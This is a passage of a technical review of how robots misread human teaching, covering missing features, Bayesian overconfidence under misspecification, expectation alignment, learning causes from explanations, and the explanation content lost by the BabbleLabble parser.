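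Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the stated goal is a real gain, but they concede that this is hard when those attributes are many and unknown. Alternatively, the person could keep replacing the goal with one that includes the attributes she currently cares about most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up. Like greedy feature teaching, this approach requires her to know what matters most and express it in the robot's terms.

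### What the guarantees assume

Teaching risk assumes that A is a linear map and that the learner's reward is linear in its observations. It can therefore overstate the danger for a more flexible learner, as can Bobu and colleagues' linear measure of alignment. Linear rewards are still common in this research. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies how robots should ask about features that a person's teaching left unclear, uses a linear reward and assumes that candidate features are available. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, also treat a person's values as a weighted sum of features, but acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use.

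Without that list, a teacher could not write down A or w*, and she needs both to compute the risk. In the published reviews of Haug and colleagues' paper (NeurIPS, 2018), one reviewer pointed out that inverse reinforcement learning is usually meant for situations in which w* is unknown. The researchers' reply eased this concern, but their model assumes that the teacher knows the full reward function and the learner's worldview. Another reviewer asked for a test of whether the method could identify which additional sensors a real system needs. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) note in *Learner-aware Teaching* that a teacher who does not know a learner's constraints can generally do no better than one who ignores them, unless the learner gives feedback.

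In the model, the teacher can also give the learner a new feature by adding a row to A. For a machine, Haug and colleagues have in mind an additional sensor, which the model assumes works perfectly as soon as it is added. A real laptop detector would miss some laptops, and a learner given only a verbal description of a feature would still need a way to measure it.

Haug and colleagues let the teacher choose only from a fixed, finite set of features. Without this restriction, she could add w* itself as a row. The learner would then see the reward, w*·φ(s), and any change it still couldn't see would not affect the reward. The risk would drop to zero in one step, whatever the learner could see before. In the five-cell example, this feature would be a gauge that reads −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on the cell. For the coffee robot, it would be a gauge of the owner's satisfaction with each moment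 of the journey. To build that gauge, an engineer would already need to know what the owner wants and how to measure it, which is what her teaching was supposed to convey.

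## Learning the wrong concept in place of the missing one

If a robot has no feature for laptops and its owner pushes its arm away from one, the robot attributes the push to a feature it does have. Repeated pushes make it more confident in this mistake. Teaching risk limits the harm this mistake can do, but does not predict what the robot will learn.

### Five pushes away from the laptop

Suppose the laptop lies between the robot's arm and the edge of the table. The owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, which also moves it 2 units further from the edge. The robot measures the arm's distance from the table edge but nothing about laptops. It considers two hypotheses, each with a probability of one half: the owner doesn't care about the edge (a weight of 0), or she wants the arm far from it (a weight of 1). It assumes she chose between the original path and the corrected one.

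Under the noisily rational model, an owner who cares about the edge picks the corrected path with probability exp(2β)/(exp(2β) + 1), where β is the rationality parameter. An owner who does not care picks it half the time.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the corrected path if she cares about the edge | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Chance of the corrected path if she does not | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief that she cares, after one correction | 0.64 | 0.52 |
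| Belief that she cares, after five corrections | 0.94 | 0.62 |

With β at 1, five pushes make the robot 94 per cent sure of something false. If the laptop later stands on the other side of the arm, the robot will steer away from the edge and towards the laptop. Fixing β at a low value only delays the error, since a robot with β at 0.1 reaches 94 per cent after about thirty pushes.

The robot becomes confident because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, and "she cares about the edge" predicts the pushes better than "she doesn't care".

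### Where belief settles when every hypothesis is wrong

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if it leaves out the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a Bayesian learner's belief narrows as evidence accumulates, even if the set is misspecified. Belief closes in on the truth if the set contains it, but otherwise narrows to one or more of the available hypotheses, and if there are several, it may keep shifting among them.

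The group consists of the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, D = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), where P(y) is the true probability of an observation y and Q(y) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it. If the owner always pushes away from the edge, the divergence is 0.13 for the hypothesis that she cares about the edge and 0.69 for the one that she doesn't. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to models with infinitely many dimensions, so a richer set of hypotheses does not remove the effect.

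The closest hypothesis depends on the situations in which the owner teaches. When the laptop is on the far side of the arm, her push moves the arm closer to the edge, which counts heavily against the edge hypothesis. With β at 1, belief in that hypothesis grows in the long run only if more than about 72 per cent of her pushes lead away from the edge. Below that share, the robot correctly concludes that she has no preference about the edge, but it learns nothing about laptops.

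At exactly 72 per cent the two hypotheses are equally wrong, and the robot's belief drifts at random instead of staying near one half. After a hundred pushes, the chance is about three in four that the robot is more than 95 per cent sure of one of them. Yang and Zhu (2018) found this behaviour in the methods biologists use to reconstruct evolutionary trees, and reported it in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*. When the candidate models were nearly equally wrong, the analysis could support one with high confidence and reject the rest.

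*Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* compares models of how neurons connect. In a direct test, the neuroscientists removed the model that had generated the data from the candidates. Probability then concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, apparently those most similar to the missing one, rather than spreading evenly. Almost all the models that ended with no probability were among the least similar to the original, so a misspecified learner's rejections can still be informative when the model it ranks highest is wrong.

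Berk's theorem applies to robots only approximately. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states it for "exogenous" learning, in which the learner's actions do not affect the evidence it receives. A robot that changes its route after each push does affect its evidence, because its owner may stop pushing once the arm happens to miss the laptop.

### Estimating whether any hypothesis explains the push

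The robot could avoid the false lesson by detecting that the push was an odd way to get away from the table edge. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built a robot that checks for this. In their example, a woman pushes a robot's arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. It does detect that the arm has moved closer to the table, so an ordinary learner would infer that she wants it lower. But she could have lowered the arm with less effort by pushing it straight down.

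Their robot therefore estimates β from each push instead of fixing it in advance:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. The denominator measures wasted effort. Suppose the owner can push in two dimensions and moves the arm 2 units away from the edge and 1 unit sideways. The squared effort is 5, but a straight push would have needed only 4, so the excess is 1 and β̂ is 1. If she moves it 3.2 units sideways instead, the excess rises to about 10 and β̂ falls to about 0.1.

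Updating beliefs about β and all the weights together would be too slow while someone is holding the arm, so the robot works in two stages. First, it converts β̂ into a probability p that the push concerned something it can represent. It then adjusts its weights by

θ′ = θ − α·p·(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path))

where α sets the size of the step. The weights in this formula are penalties, so a feature that the push increased becomes less costly. An ordinary learner sets p to 1 every time. When p is close to zero, the robot leaves its weights almost unchanged.

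To calibrate p, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed robot arm once while it carried a cup. Each person corrected the hand's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The researchers then computed β̂ from the recordings as if the robot's model had included only some of these features. The estimates were significantly higher when the model included the feature the person meant to correct (p-value = 0.0017), and close to zero when it did not. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the included ones, so an ordinary learner would have had plenty of false evidence.

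In a second experiment, 12 people corrected the robot while it learned. In two of the four tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each kind. The researchers showed each participant the faulty path and the desired one, then compared the new method with an ordinary learner. They measured regret, the difference in features between the robot's actual path and the desired one.

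Estimating β significantly reduced regret when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001). The two methods did equally well when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991), so estimating β did not interfere with learning from valid corrections. Participants also reported fewer problems with unintended learning, such as having to undo the effects of their own corrections (p = 0.0046).

They did not rate the cautious robot significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). The robot had avoided learning something wrong, but it still hadn't learned what they wanted. If someone straightens the cup and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, it will hold the next cup just as badly. To do better, it would have to acquire that feature.

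The study also had only 12 participants, 10 of whom had technical backgrounds. The calibration relied on recordings in which the researchers knew what each person meant to correct, and a household robot would rarely have such recordings.

### When the warning fails

In 2020, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to full demonstrations, where the robot has time to update its beliefs about the weights and β together. They call β "situational confidence" and suggest that if every hypothesis has a low β, the robot could stop and ask what the person meant, or dismiss the input and carry on.

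Twelve people guided an arm with a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop, and the researchers varied what they asked people to do:

- **Avoid the laptop.** Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weight with high confidence. Two passed too near the laptop, which lowered the confidence for the whole set.
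- **Keep the cup away from your body.** The robot had no feature for this, so its belief stayed spread across all the weights, at the lowest values of β.
- **Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position.** Some of the demonstrations now also kept well clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop.
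- **Keep the cup close to the table.** The robot had this feature, but a single demonstration left it unsure. Its formula favoured dropping the cup to table height at once, whereas most people lowered it gradually. With all 12 demonstrations, it found the right weight.

The third result shows the method's main weakness, which is that β stays high when a substitute concept fits the teaching well, and that is when the substitute causes most trouble. In the two-path example, if the laptop lies exactly between the arm and the edge, the best push away from the laptop is also the best push away from the edge, so no effort is wasted and the robot gets no warning. Other demonstrations in the third task took the shortest route that avoided the person's body and ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence in these was low. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, confidence was still lower than when people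 had really been avoiding the laptop.

The fourth result is a false alarm. Low confidence can mean that a feature is missing, but it can also mean that the robot has the wrong model of how people demonstrate a feature it already has. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell these causes apart. They also expect missing features to become harder to detect as the hypothesis space grows, because a flexible learner can nearly always find some hypothesis that fits a single demonstration. The robot would then need many varied demonstrations to establish that no hypothesis fits them all.

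### When the feature is present but poorly demonstrated

Even a robot that can represent a cup's distance from a laptop learns little about that feature from someone who attends only to the cup's tilt. Merker and colleagues detect this neglect from variation across demonstrations. If someone consistently keeps the cup away from the laptop, the distances will be similar each time, so widely varying distances give the robot a reason to ask about the laptop.

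Features differ in how much variation counts as wide, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who pursue a feature and others who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. The robot then compares every set of neglected features and picks the one that best explains the variation it observed. Four features give 16 sets and eight give 256, so before this comparison a language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as distance to a fork.

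The robot then tells the person, "I am uncertain how to handle [feature name]", and asks for another demonstration that focuses on that feature. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it relies mainly on the new ones for that feature and on the old ones for the other features.

In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more that it requested. It recovered the person's goals better than robots that made requests about random features, and came close to one that was told which features the person had neglected. The advantage varied with the pair of neglected features. When the demonstrations neglected only closeness to the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that served the other three goals often served this one too. The test favours the method because the simulated people followed the same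 per-feature model of attention that the robot assumed.

Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm under three conditions. The robot asked for a demonstration without guidance, first showed the path it would take, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the paths the robot would choose, as a share of the range between the worst and best paths available.

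| Robot's request | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Shows its current path | −0.016 |
| Names the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the gain was only about 2 per cent of the range and depended heavily on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, the change after naming a feature was −0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The weighting is justified only if the robot has told the person what to focus on, so naming the feature still has a purpose, but the study does not show that it led people to give better demonstrations.

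When the robot named a feature, most participants reported emphasising it, whereas those who watched the robot's path often misidentified the problem. Even so, some took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved the cup as far away as they could. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the effort participants reported. Five preferred it, five preferred to see the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance.

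The real robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test how well it could detect neglect with human teachers. The researchers also told participants to care about all four goals, so nobody was truly indifferent to the laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* builds on this kind of detection but has the robot ask people to compare paths rather than give another demonstration.

None of this would help a robot that lacks the laptop feature, because it cannot measure how much distance from the laptop varies. If the laptop moved between demonstrations, the robot might detect that distance from the table edge varied and ask the owner about that instead. The question would be about the wrong feature, but it might alert her to what the robot was getting wrong.

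### When the learner had the right concept available

A robot can also learn the wrong rule when it could represent the right one. Suppose the robot has features for both the laptop and the table edge, and each push moves the arm 2 units further from both. With β at 1, "avoid the laptop" and "avoid the edge" each give the corrected path a probability of 0.88. If the robot starts with equal belief in the two rules, it stays at 50 per cent for each, however many pushes it gets. A learner that has to commit to one rule may choose the edge and behave correctly until someone moves the laptop. This is misgeneralization without a missing concept, because the teaching did not distinguish the intended goal from the other one.

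The two failures look the same until the laptop moves. If the owner moves it to the other side of the arm and pushes again, this time towards the edge, the robot with both features raises its belief in "avoid the laptop" from 50 to 88 per cent, and a second such push raises it to 98. The robot with only the edge feature lowers its belief that she cares about the edge from 94 to 80 per cent. More such pushes would eventually correct this false belief, but the robot would still carry coffee over the laptop.

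## When teacher and learner hold different causal beliefs

A robot can have every feature its owner relies on and still misunderstand her goal if the two disagree about what causes what. Suppose a robot can measure time, tilt and spilled coffee, and its owner, who is in a hurry, tells it to bring her coffee as fast as it can. She doesn't mention spilling because she believes that the gripper always keeps the cup level, but the cup tips when the arm swings quickly.

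| Motion | Time | What the owner expects | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing | 2 seconds | Full cup | Spilled coffee |
| Gentle | 3 seconds | Full cup | Full cup |

If the reward is −1 per second, the swing scores −2 and the gentle motion −3, whoever does the calculation, so the robot swings the cup and spills the coffee. In the stacking example, the learner lacked a fact that its teacher took for granted, whereas here the robot's belief is correct and the owner's is wrong.

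### Expectation alignment

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) define this kind of failure formally. They start with the human's model of the task, which contains the possible situations (states), the actions the robot can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a starting state, and a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. The robot's model has the same states and starting state, but its actions and probabilities can differ.

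The human's wishes form an expectation set. Each expectation is a triple of some states, a comparison sign and a number from 0 to 1. It constrains how often the robot visits those states, with later visits counting for less. The owner's set contains ⟨{spilled}, =, 0⟩, which means the robot must never spill, and ⟨{delivered full}, >, 0⟩, which means it must sometimes reach the state in which she has a full cup. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't claim that people think in such numbers.

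The robot never receives this set. The human gives it a reward function that she thinks will lead it to meet her expectations, and two definitions describe how this can go wrong:

- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy she thinks the robot might choose under it would meet all her expectations in her own model.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model violates at least one expectation there.

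The reward of −1 per second meets both definitions. In the owner's model, the best policy is to swing the cup, and it arrives full, but in the robot's model the same policy spills it. She could fix this reward by adding a penalty of more than 1 for a spill. But spills never happen in her model, so the penalty would make no difference there, and she has no reason to think of it.

### When no reward satisfies both models

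Some disagreements cannot be repaired this way. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove in Theorem 1 that for some pairs of models and some expectation sets, every reward the human finds sufficient is misspecified for the robot. Their proof uses a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and a supervisor who mistakes each switch for the other.

The same thing can happen with coffee. Suppose the owner believes that holding the cup by the rim keeps it level and holding it by the handle tips it, when the opposite is true. Suppose also that the reward can score only the choice of grip. If the rim scores higher, she approves of the reward, but the robot holds the cup by the rim and spills the coffee. If the handle scores higher, the robot delivers a full cup, but she would reject the reward because she expects a spill. If the two grips tie, she might accept the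 reward because she trusts the robot to choose the rim, but both grips are then optimal for the robot, so it may choose the rim and spill the coffee.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the robot should look for an expectation-aligned policy, one that meets the human's expectations in the robot's own model, rather than a single "true" reward that holds in both models. If the robot can't find such a policy, it should recognise that.

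The proof depends on the reward function scoring actions. The robot with the switches can't act once it reaches an end state, so it can be rewarded only for pressing a switch. If the coffee owner could reward the arrival of a full cup, the same reward would work under both models. She would expect the robot to take the cup by the rim, but it would take the handle, and the cup would arrive full. Rewarding outcomes therefore avoids this particular problem, but only if the teacher mentions the outcome, which the owner in a hurry left out because she thought it was guaranteed.

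### Working back from a reward to expectations

The robot can partly reconstruct what the owner left out. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm assumes that it knows her model, that she expects it to act optimally, and that her expectations consist of states to visit and states to avoid. It then works as follows:

1. In the human's model, find every state that no optimal policy visits. Any state she wants the robot to avoid must be among these, since otherwise she would not have accepted the reward.
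2. In the same model, find every state that all optimal policies visit. Any state she wants it to visit must be among these.
3. In the robot's model, look for a policy that visits all the second group and avoids all the first. If one exists, use it.
4. If none exists, pick a state that stands in the way and ask whether the robot really needs to avoid it or visit it. Keep the requirement if she confirms it, drop it if she doesn't, and search again.

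In the coffee example, the owner's best policy never reaches "spilled" and always reaches "delivered full". The gentle motion meets both requirements in the robot's model, so the robot chooses it without asking. If a chair blocked the usual route, the robot might have to ask whether it could pass over a part of the desk that the owner never expected it to use.

Inferring the teacher's expectations directly from high and low rewards would be less reliable, because people also reward intermediate steps to steer a robot towards a solution, and they leave out states they think are certain or impossible.

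Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five types of grid world, with four grid sizes and five random versions of each. The human's model contained errors about such things as obstacles, usable doors or a movable walkway. They compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated reward as evidence of the true one and asks no questions. These are the averages for the largest grids:

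| Environment | Grid | Questions asked | Time in seconds | Expectations violated by inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The new algorithm is guaranteed not to choose a policy that violates an expectation, and it asked about only a small share of the states. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. However, no people took part in the tests, and the program instead looked up each answer in the true expectation set. The guarantee therefore covers a user who always answers correctly and whose beliefs are already available to the robot.

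*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) drops the second of these assumptions and gives the robot a set of models that the user might hold. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. She expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. She may want to do both, but doesn't ask because she thinks they are unavoidable. The robot finds the states that every route must pass through in each possible user model, and asks first about those it can't reach. In three of the four environments, on 8 × 8 grids, it needed an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every such state. This test also had no human users. The method covers places a user expects the robot to visit, whereas the coffee owner left out something the robot should avoid.

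### Learning causes from explanations

The owner and the robot could also settle their disagreement by explaining what causes what. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help agents that otherwise learn by trial and error from rewards. An agent entered a simulated room with four objects and had to choose the odd one out, such as the only green object. Other properties came in pairs, so the agent had to compare all four.

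During training, a program generated a sentence describing the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent before each choice, and another explaining why the choice was right or wrong after it. The agent learned to predict these sentences as an additional output, and received none during testing. Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90 per cent of the time. Agents trained without explanations learned it partially in two dimensions and performed near chance in three.

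Two further experiments concerned causes more directly. In one, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Some agents also received explanations, which mentioned only one of the three properties. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations favoured colour, the easiest feature, whereas those trained with explanations chose the object that was unique in the explained property more than 85 per cent of the time.

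In the other experiment, the property that earned rewards changed from one episode to the next. The agent had three trials in which it could use a "magic wand" to change an object's colour, shape or texture, and a fourth trial, worth ten times as much, in which it had to choose without the wand. In the harder version, it had to alter one object and then pick the object that had previously matched it, which was now unique. Only agents trained with explanations learned to do this. They were not told the answer at test time, so they had learned to find causes by experiment.

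Explanations helped the agents only under certain conditions. The agents had to predict the explanations, and receiving them as input did not help. The explanations also had to concern what the agent was doing. Sentences about other objects in the room helped much less, and sentences drawn at random from any room did not help at all. In the wand task, the agents failed without feedback on why a choice was right or wrong. The agents began with no knowledge of language, so they needed many repetitions of similar sentences, whereas a person can learn from one.

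Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a learner that can use a single message. It plays simple video games with hidden rules, such as "yellow objects are deadly", and considers candidate theories T, each a small program that simulates the game. It combines its experience E with advice L from an earlier player:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that a player who believed theory T would write advice L. In tests with ten games and 120 people, advice reduced risky moves and sped up important discoveries for both people and the machine learner. The machine learner builds its theories from the same vocabulary of rules that defines the games, so the tests do not examine concept mismatch.

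If adding a reason to training examples helps a learner, that doesn't prove the learner used the reason's content. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small language model on maths answers that ended with the result in a box, then counted how often it boxed answers to other questions. The rate was 10.3 per cent after training on examples alone and 94.5 per cent when each example also stated that the model always boxes its final answer. But adding a sentence that said only that the question was one of a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5 per cent, and the researchers can't explain why. Their "reason" was a general policy rather than a cause, so the experiment shows the need for controls more than it tests causal learning.

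### When the "because" is false

Explanations can convey false causal beliefs as well as true ones, so a robot should not simply adopt its owner's causal model. Suppose she says, "Swing it across, because the gripper keeps the cup level." Her goal, a full cup soon, is sound, but the gripper does not keep the cup level. A robot that adopted her model would expect the swing to deliver a full cup, and would spill it. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the rewards fitted three properties equally well, and the agents followed whichever one the explanations named, so a consistently wrong explanation would probably have misled them too.

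Colas and colleagues' learner is partly protected because it treats advice as evidence that experience can outweigh. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gives the owner's claim a probability of 50 per cent, and that she is nine times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing the claim raises the probability to 90 per cent. The robot then swings a cup of water over the sink, and the cup tips. If the chance of tipping was 1 per cent under her claim and 50 per cent otherwise, the probability that her claim is true falls to about 15 per cent. But the formula uses the same T for the world and for the speaker's beliefs, so the robot can't represent the possibility that the gripper works one way and the owner thinks it works another. It can discount her claim, but it can't use her mistake to work out what she wanted.

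In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), a system watches a person perform tasks with known goals and estimates how she thinks her actions work. On a new task, it uses those estimated beliefs to infer the result she intended, then chooses the action whose real effect comes closest to that result. It needs several known tasks because a person's behaviour on a single task could be explained by a belief that every action leads to success. In a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and the system could use them to help the players land.

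The coffee robot could do the same. The owner believes a swing produces a full cup, so a full cup is probably what she wants, and the gentle motion is the way to get it. A full cup takes three seconds instead of the two she expected, so the robot may have to ask whether she cares more about fullness or speed. It also has to separate the result she wants from the method she named. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which conflating the two even slightly leads a learner to a severely misaligned goal.

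This approach relies on the robot being right about the gripper. Reddy and colleagues assume that the system knows the real dynamics or learns them separately. If an engineer has fitted a self-levelling gripper and nobody has updated the robot's model, the owner's explanation is correct and the robot moves slowly for no reason. The robot could easily check this with a swing over the sink, but some claims are dangerous to test, such as a forager's warning that red mushrooms with white spots are deadly, an example from Colas and colleagues.

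Even when the robot is right, silently correcting for the owner's mistake can reinforce it. Her coffee arrives full, which seems to confirm that the gripper keeps cups level, and she may rely on that belief the next time she steers the arm by hand.

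## Explanations that are discarded without notice

Silent dropping means discarding part or all of what a teacher said without telling her. If an owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and her robot only holds the cup straighter, it has silently dropped the part about the laptop. A robot that misreads a push had to guess the reason for it, but this owner stated her reason, and the robot lost it while converting her words into a form it could use.

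The loss can take three forms. The robot may find no way to interpret the sentence, reject all of it and carry on as before. It may skip the words it doesn't recognise, keeping "Don't spill" but dropping "on my laptop". Or it may misread a word, for example by matching "laptop" to the closest word it has, "lap", and keeping the cup away from the owner's lap. An attentive owner may notice a rejected sentence, because nothing changes. Skipped and misread words are harder to spot, because the robot does change its behaviour and so seems to have understood.

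### How BabbleLabble turns a sentence into labels

Hancock and colleagues counted what their system, BabbleLabble, lost when it trained text classifiers from explanations. In one of their tasks, an annotator reads a news sentence, decides whether the two people named in it are married, and types a reason. One reason was "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2." BabbleLabble converts this into a small program, called a labelling function, that returns "married" when "her husband" appears within three words of the second name and otherwise abstains. BabbleLabble can then run the function on thousands of unlabelled sentences. The other two tasks ask whether a chemical causes a disease and whether a kinase, a type of enzyme, acts on a protein.

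An explanation goes through four stages, and content can disappear at each:

1. The parser applies about 200 rule templates that turn words into symbols and combine the symbols into functions. It may ignore any number of words that match no rule. It returns every reading it can build, on average about four per explanation.
2. The filters remove functions that mislabel the annotator's own example, that give every example the same label, or that duplicate another function. If several functions from one explanation are left, only the one that applies to the fewest examples survives.
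3. The label aggregator combines the functions' votes into one probability for each sentence. It estimates each function's accuracy from its agreement with the others, and gives less weight to functions that often conflict with them.
4. The classifier, a logistic regression, learns from these probabilities and from general grammatical features of the sentences. It has no access to the explanations, so anything that did not affect the labels is gone.

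The filters can resolve some ambiguities. For example, "right" in "right before" could mean "immediately" or "to the right", but the second reading usually mislabels the annotator's own example. Ignoring unknown words helps the parser cope with typing errors, but it also lets the parser skip a word that matters, and BabbleLabble never shows the annotator what it left out.

### What happened to ninety explanations

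Hancock and colleagues gave the system 30 explanations for each task and compared its functions with parses they had written by hand.

| Task | Candidate functions | Functions kept | Correct among those kept | Explanations that contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 156 | 19 | 84% | 11 |
| Chemical and disease | 102 | 28 | 89% | 2 |
| Protein and kinase | 122 | 20 | 85% | 10 |

At most one function survives from each explanation, and 67 survived from the 90 explanations, so 23 explanations contributed nothing. About 58 of the surviving functions were correct and nine were wrong readings. Roughly a third of the explanations were therefore discarded or misread. These counts do not show how often the parser skipped words, because a function can be correct even when the parser has ignored a few unimportant words.

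The filters caused little of this loss. In the marriage task, about 16 of the 156 candidates were correct before filtering, and about 16 of the 19 that remained were correct. The pattern was the same in the protein task. When an explanation produced no correct function, it was usually because the parser had failed to build one.

Hancock and colleagues attribute 4 per cent of these failures to concepts that the grammar did not support, such as "the subject of the sentence", and another 2 per cent to human error. Nearly all the rest came from unfamiliar wording. One annotator wrote "the order of appearance is X, Y", for example, where the parser expected "X comes before Y". In these cases the learner could represent the concept but had no link from the teacher's phrase to it, so the failure was one of grounding. (The percentages must come from a larger set than these 90 explanations. About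 32 of the 90 lacked a correct function, and 2 per cent of 32 is less than one.)

The 4 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often people would go beyond a learner's concepts if they spoke freely. The annotators had a list of the supported predicates, with an example of each. Before the experiments, Hancock and colleagues had also collected 500 explanations of the marriage task from online workers and extended the grammar to cover the predicates these workers used most. The explanations about chemicals were translated into English from existing Python functions. Only two of the 30 explanations for that task were lost, compared with 21 of 60 for the other two tasks combined. Someone talking to a robot at home would have neither a list of predicates nor a program to translate.

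### The case that dropping is harmless

Despite these losses, a better parser would hardly have helped. Hancock and colleagues simulated a perfect parser by hand and compared the resulting classifiers by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The average F1 was 46.6 with the ordinary parser and 46.8 with the perfect one. In the marriage task, the ordinary parser did slightly better, at 50.1 against 49.8. Removing the filters had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 31.2.

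A teacher's rule may be inaccurate even when the machine interprets it correctly. One annotator explained a positive label by saying that "husband" occurs right before person 1. The function that correctly translated this explanation had an accuracy of 13.6 per cent, while an incorrect one that looked before person 2 reached 66.2 per cent. When Hancock and colleagues changed one predicate at a time in correct functions, they found a more accurate variant 57 per cent of the time. However, they searched on the test set, so some variants may have scored higher by luck.

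The classifier can also recover content that the parser lost. In the chemical-disease task, it gave high weights to the phrases "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of". Neither phrase appeared in any explanation, but both occurred often enough in sentences labelled by other functions for the classifier to learn them.

This argument is good for a learner judged by its average score. It works when explanations overlap, so that others make up for a lost one, and when the lost content affects many examples, so that the classifier can recover it from the data.

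### What a rare condition loses

An average score would not reveal the loss of a condition that is rare but vital. The marriage test set contains 2,697 sentences, of which about 216 describe married couples. A classifier that finds half of these couples and is right in half of its positive answers has an F1 of 50. If it misses one more couple, its F1 falls by about 0.35, which lowers the average over the three tasks by 0.12. The two parsers differed by 0.2 on that average, so the comparison could not show whether the ordinary parser had lost a condition that decides one or two sentences. F1 also counts every missed sentence equally, regardless of its importance.

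The filters are unlikely to catch a lost exception. One annotator in the protein task gave three conditions for a positive label: "by" or "with" occurs between the protein and the kinase, "no", "not" and "none" do not, and the two names are fewer than ten words apart. BabbleLabble's grammar covers negation, but if it did not, and the parser skipped the second condition, the function would give a positive label to a sentence denying that the kinase acts on the protein. It would still pass the check against the annotator's own example, because that example contains no "not". Teachers usually mention an exception while looking at a case where it does not apply, so testing the learner on that case will not show that it has dropped the exception.

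If the parser builds one function with the exception and one without, the preference for the narrowest function favours the complete version. But if the exception never occurs in the unlabelled sentences, both versions label them identically. The filter then removes one as redundant, and the labels give no basis for choosing which to keep. The aggregator may also underrate a separate function for a rare exception, because that function contradicts the broader ones whenever it applies, and the aggregator treats frequent conflict as a sign of low accuracy.

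The same holds for the coffee robot. If its usual route crosses the laptop on one trip in 200, a robot that ignores the words "on my laptop" still makes 99.5 per cent of its trips without endangering the laptop. The parser has a record of the words it ignored, so it could easily reduce this danger by showing them to the owner or prompting her to clarify them.

### Other ways of using explanations

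Whether a parsing error does any harm depends on what the learner does next. A system that Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell published in 2017 trains its parser and classifier together, and uses the parsed explanations as features for the classifier instead of as functions that label more data. Hancock and colleagues tried this use of explanations with their own parsers:

| Use of the explanations | Average F1, ordinary parser | Average F1, perfect parser |
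|---|---|---|
| As functions that label new data | 46.6 | 46.8 |
| As features for the classifier | 37.1 | 42.3 |

When explanations are used as features, a perfect parser adds 5.2 points. Hancock and colleagues credit the advantage of functions to the unlabelled data and the larger set of features the classifier can learn from it. A learner with little unlabelled data is therefore less likely to make up for what its parser drops.

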